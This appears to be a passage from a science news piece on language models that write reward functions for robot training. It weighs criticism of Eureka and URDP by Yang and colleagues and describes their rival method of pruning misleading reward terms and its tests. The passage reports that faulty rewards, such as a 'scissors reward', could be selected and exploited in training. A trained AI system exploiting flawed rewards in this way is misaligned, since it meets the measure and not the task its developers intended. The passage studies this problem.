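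Yang and colleagues propose a rival method, so they had an interest in finding faults in the existing ones, and they give no corresponding percentages for their own. Some of them also seem to have worked on URDP. The percentages cover all the generated rewards, not just the ones the systems selected. Eureka would usually discard the scissors reward because its task score measures whether the robot succeeded. Driving has no simple test of success that covers safety, comfort and courtesy, so more of the faulty rewards could be selected.

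The rival method tries to remove misleading terms before training on the new task. Yang and colleagues first trained policies on 14 other tasks with many different weightings of the reward terms, and used the results to estimate which terms affect success. The language model must then leave out the others. On six new tasks, its rewards led to an average success rate of 85 per cent without revision. The earlier training runs take a lot of computation, but their results can be reused for many later tasks.

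Yang and colleagues also checked the rewards against recordings of a real robot that a person controlled remotely. Each of three tasks had 25 successful and 25 failed attempts, giving 625 pairs of one success and one failure per task. Rewards that a language model wrote without this guidance ranked the successful attempt higher in 54 per cent of pairs on average, barely better than guessing. Rewards written with the guidance did so in 96.5 per cent. The researchers did not train the real robot on these rewards, so the test does not cover new behaviour that the robot might discover in training.
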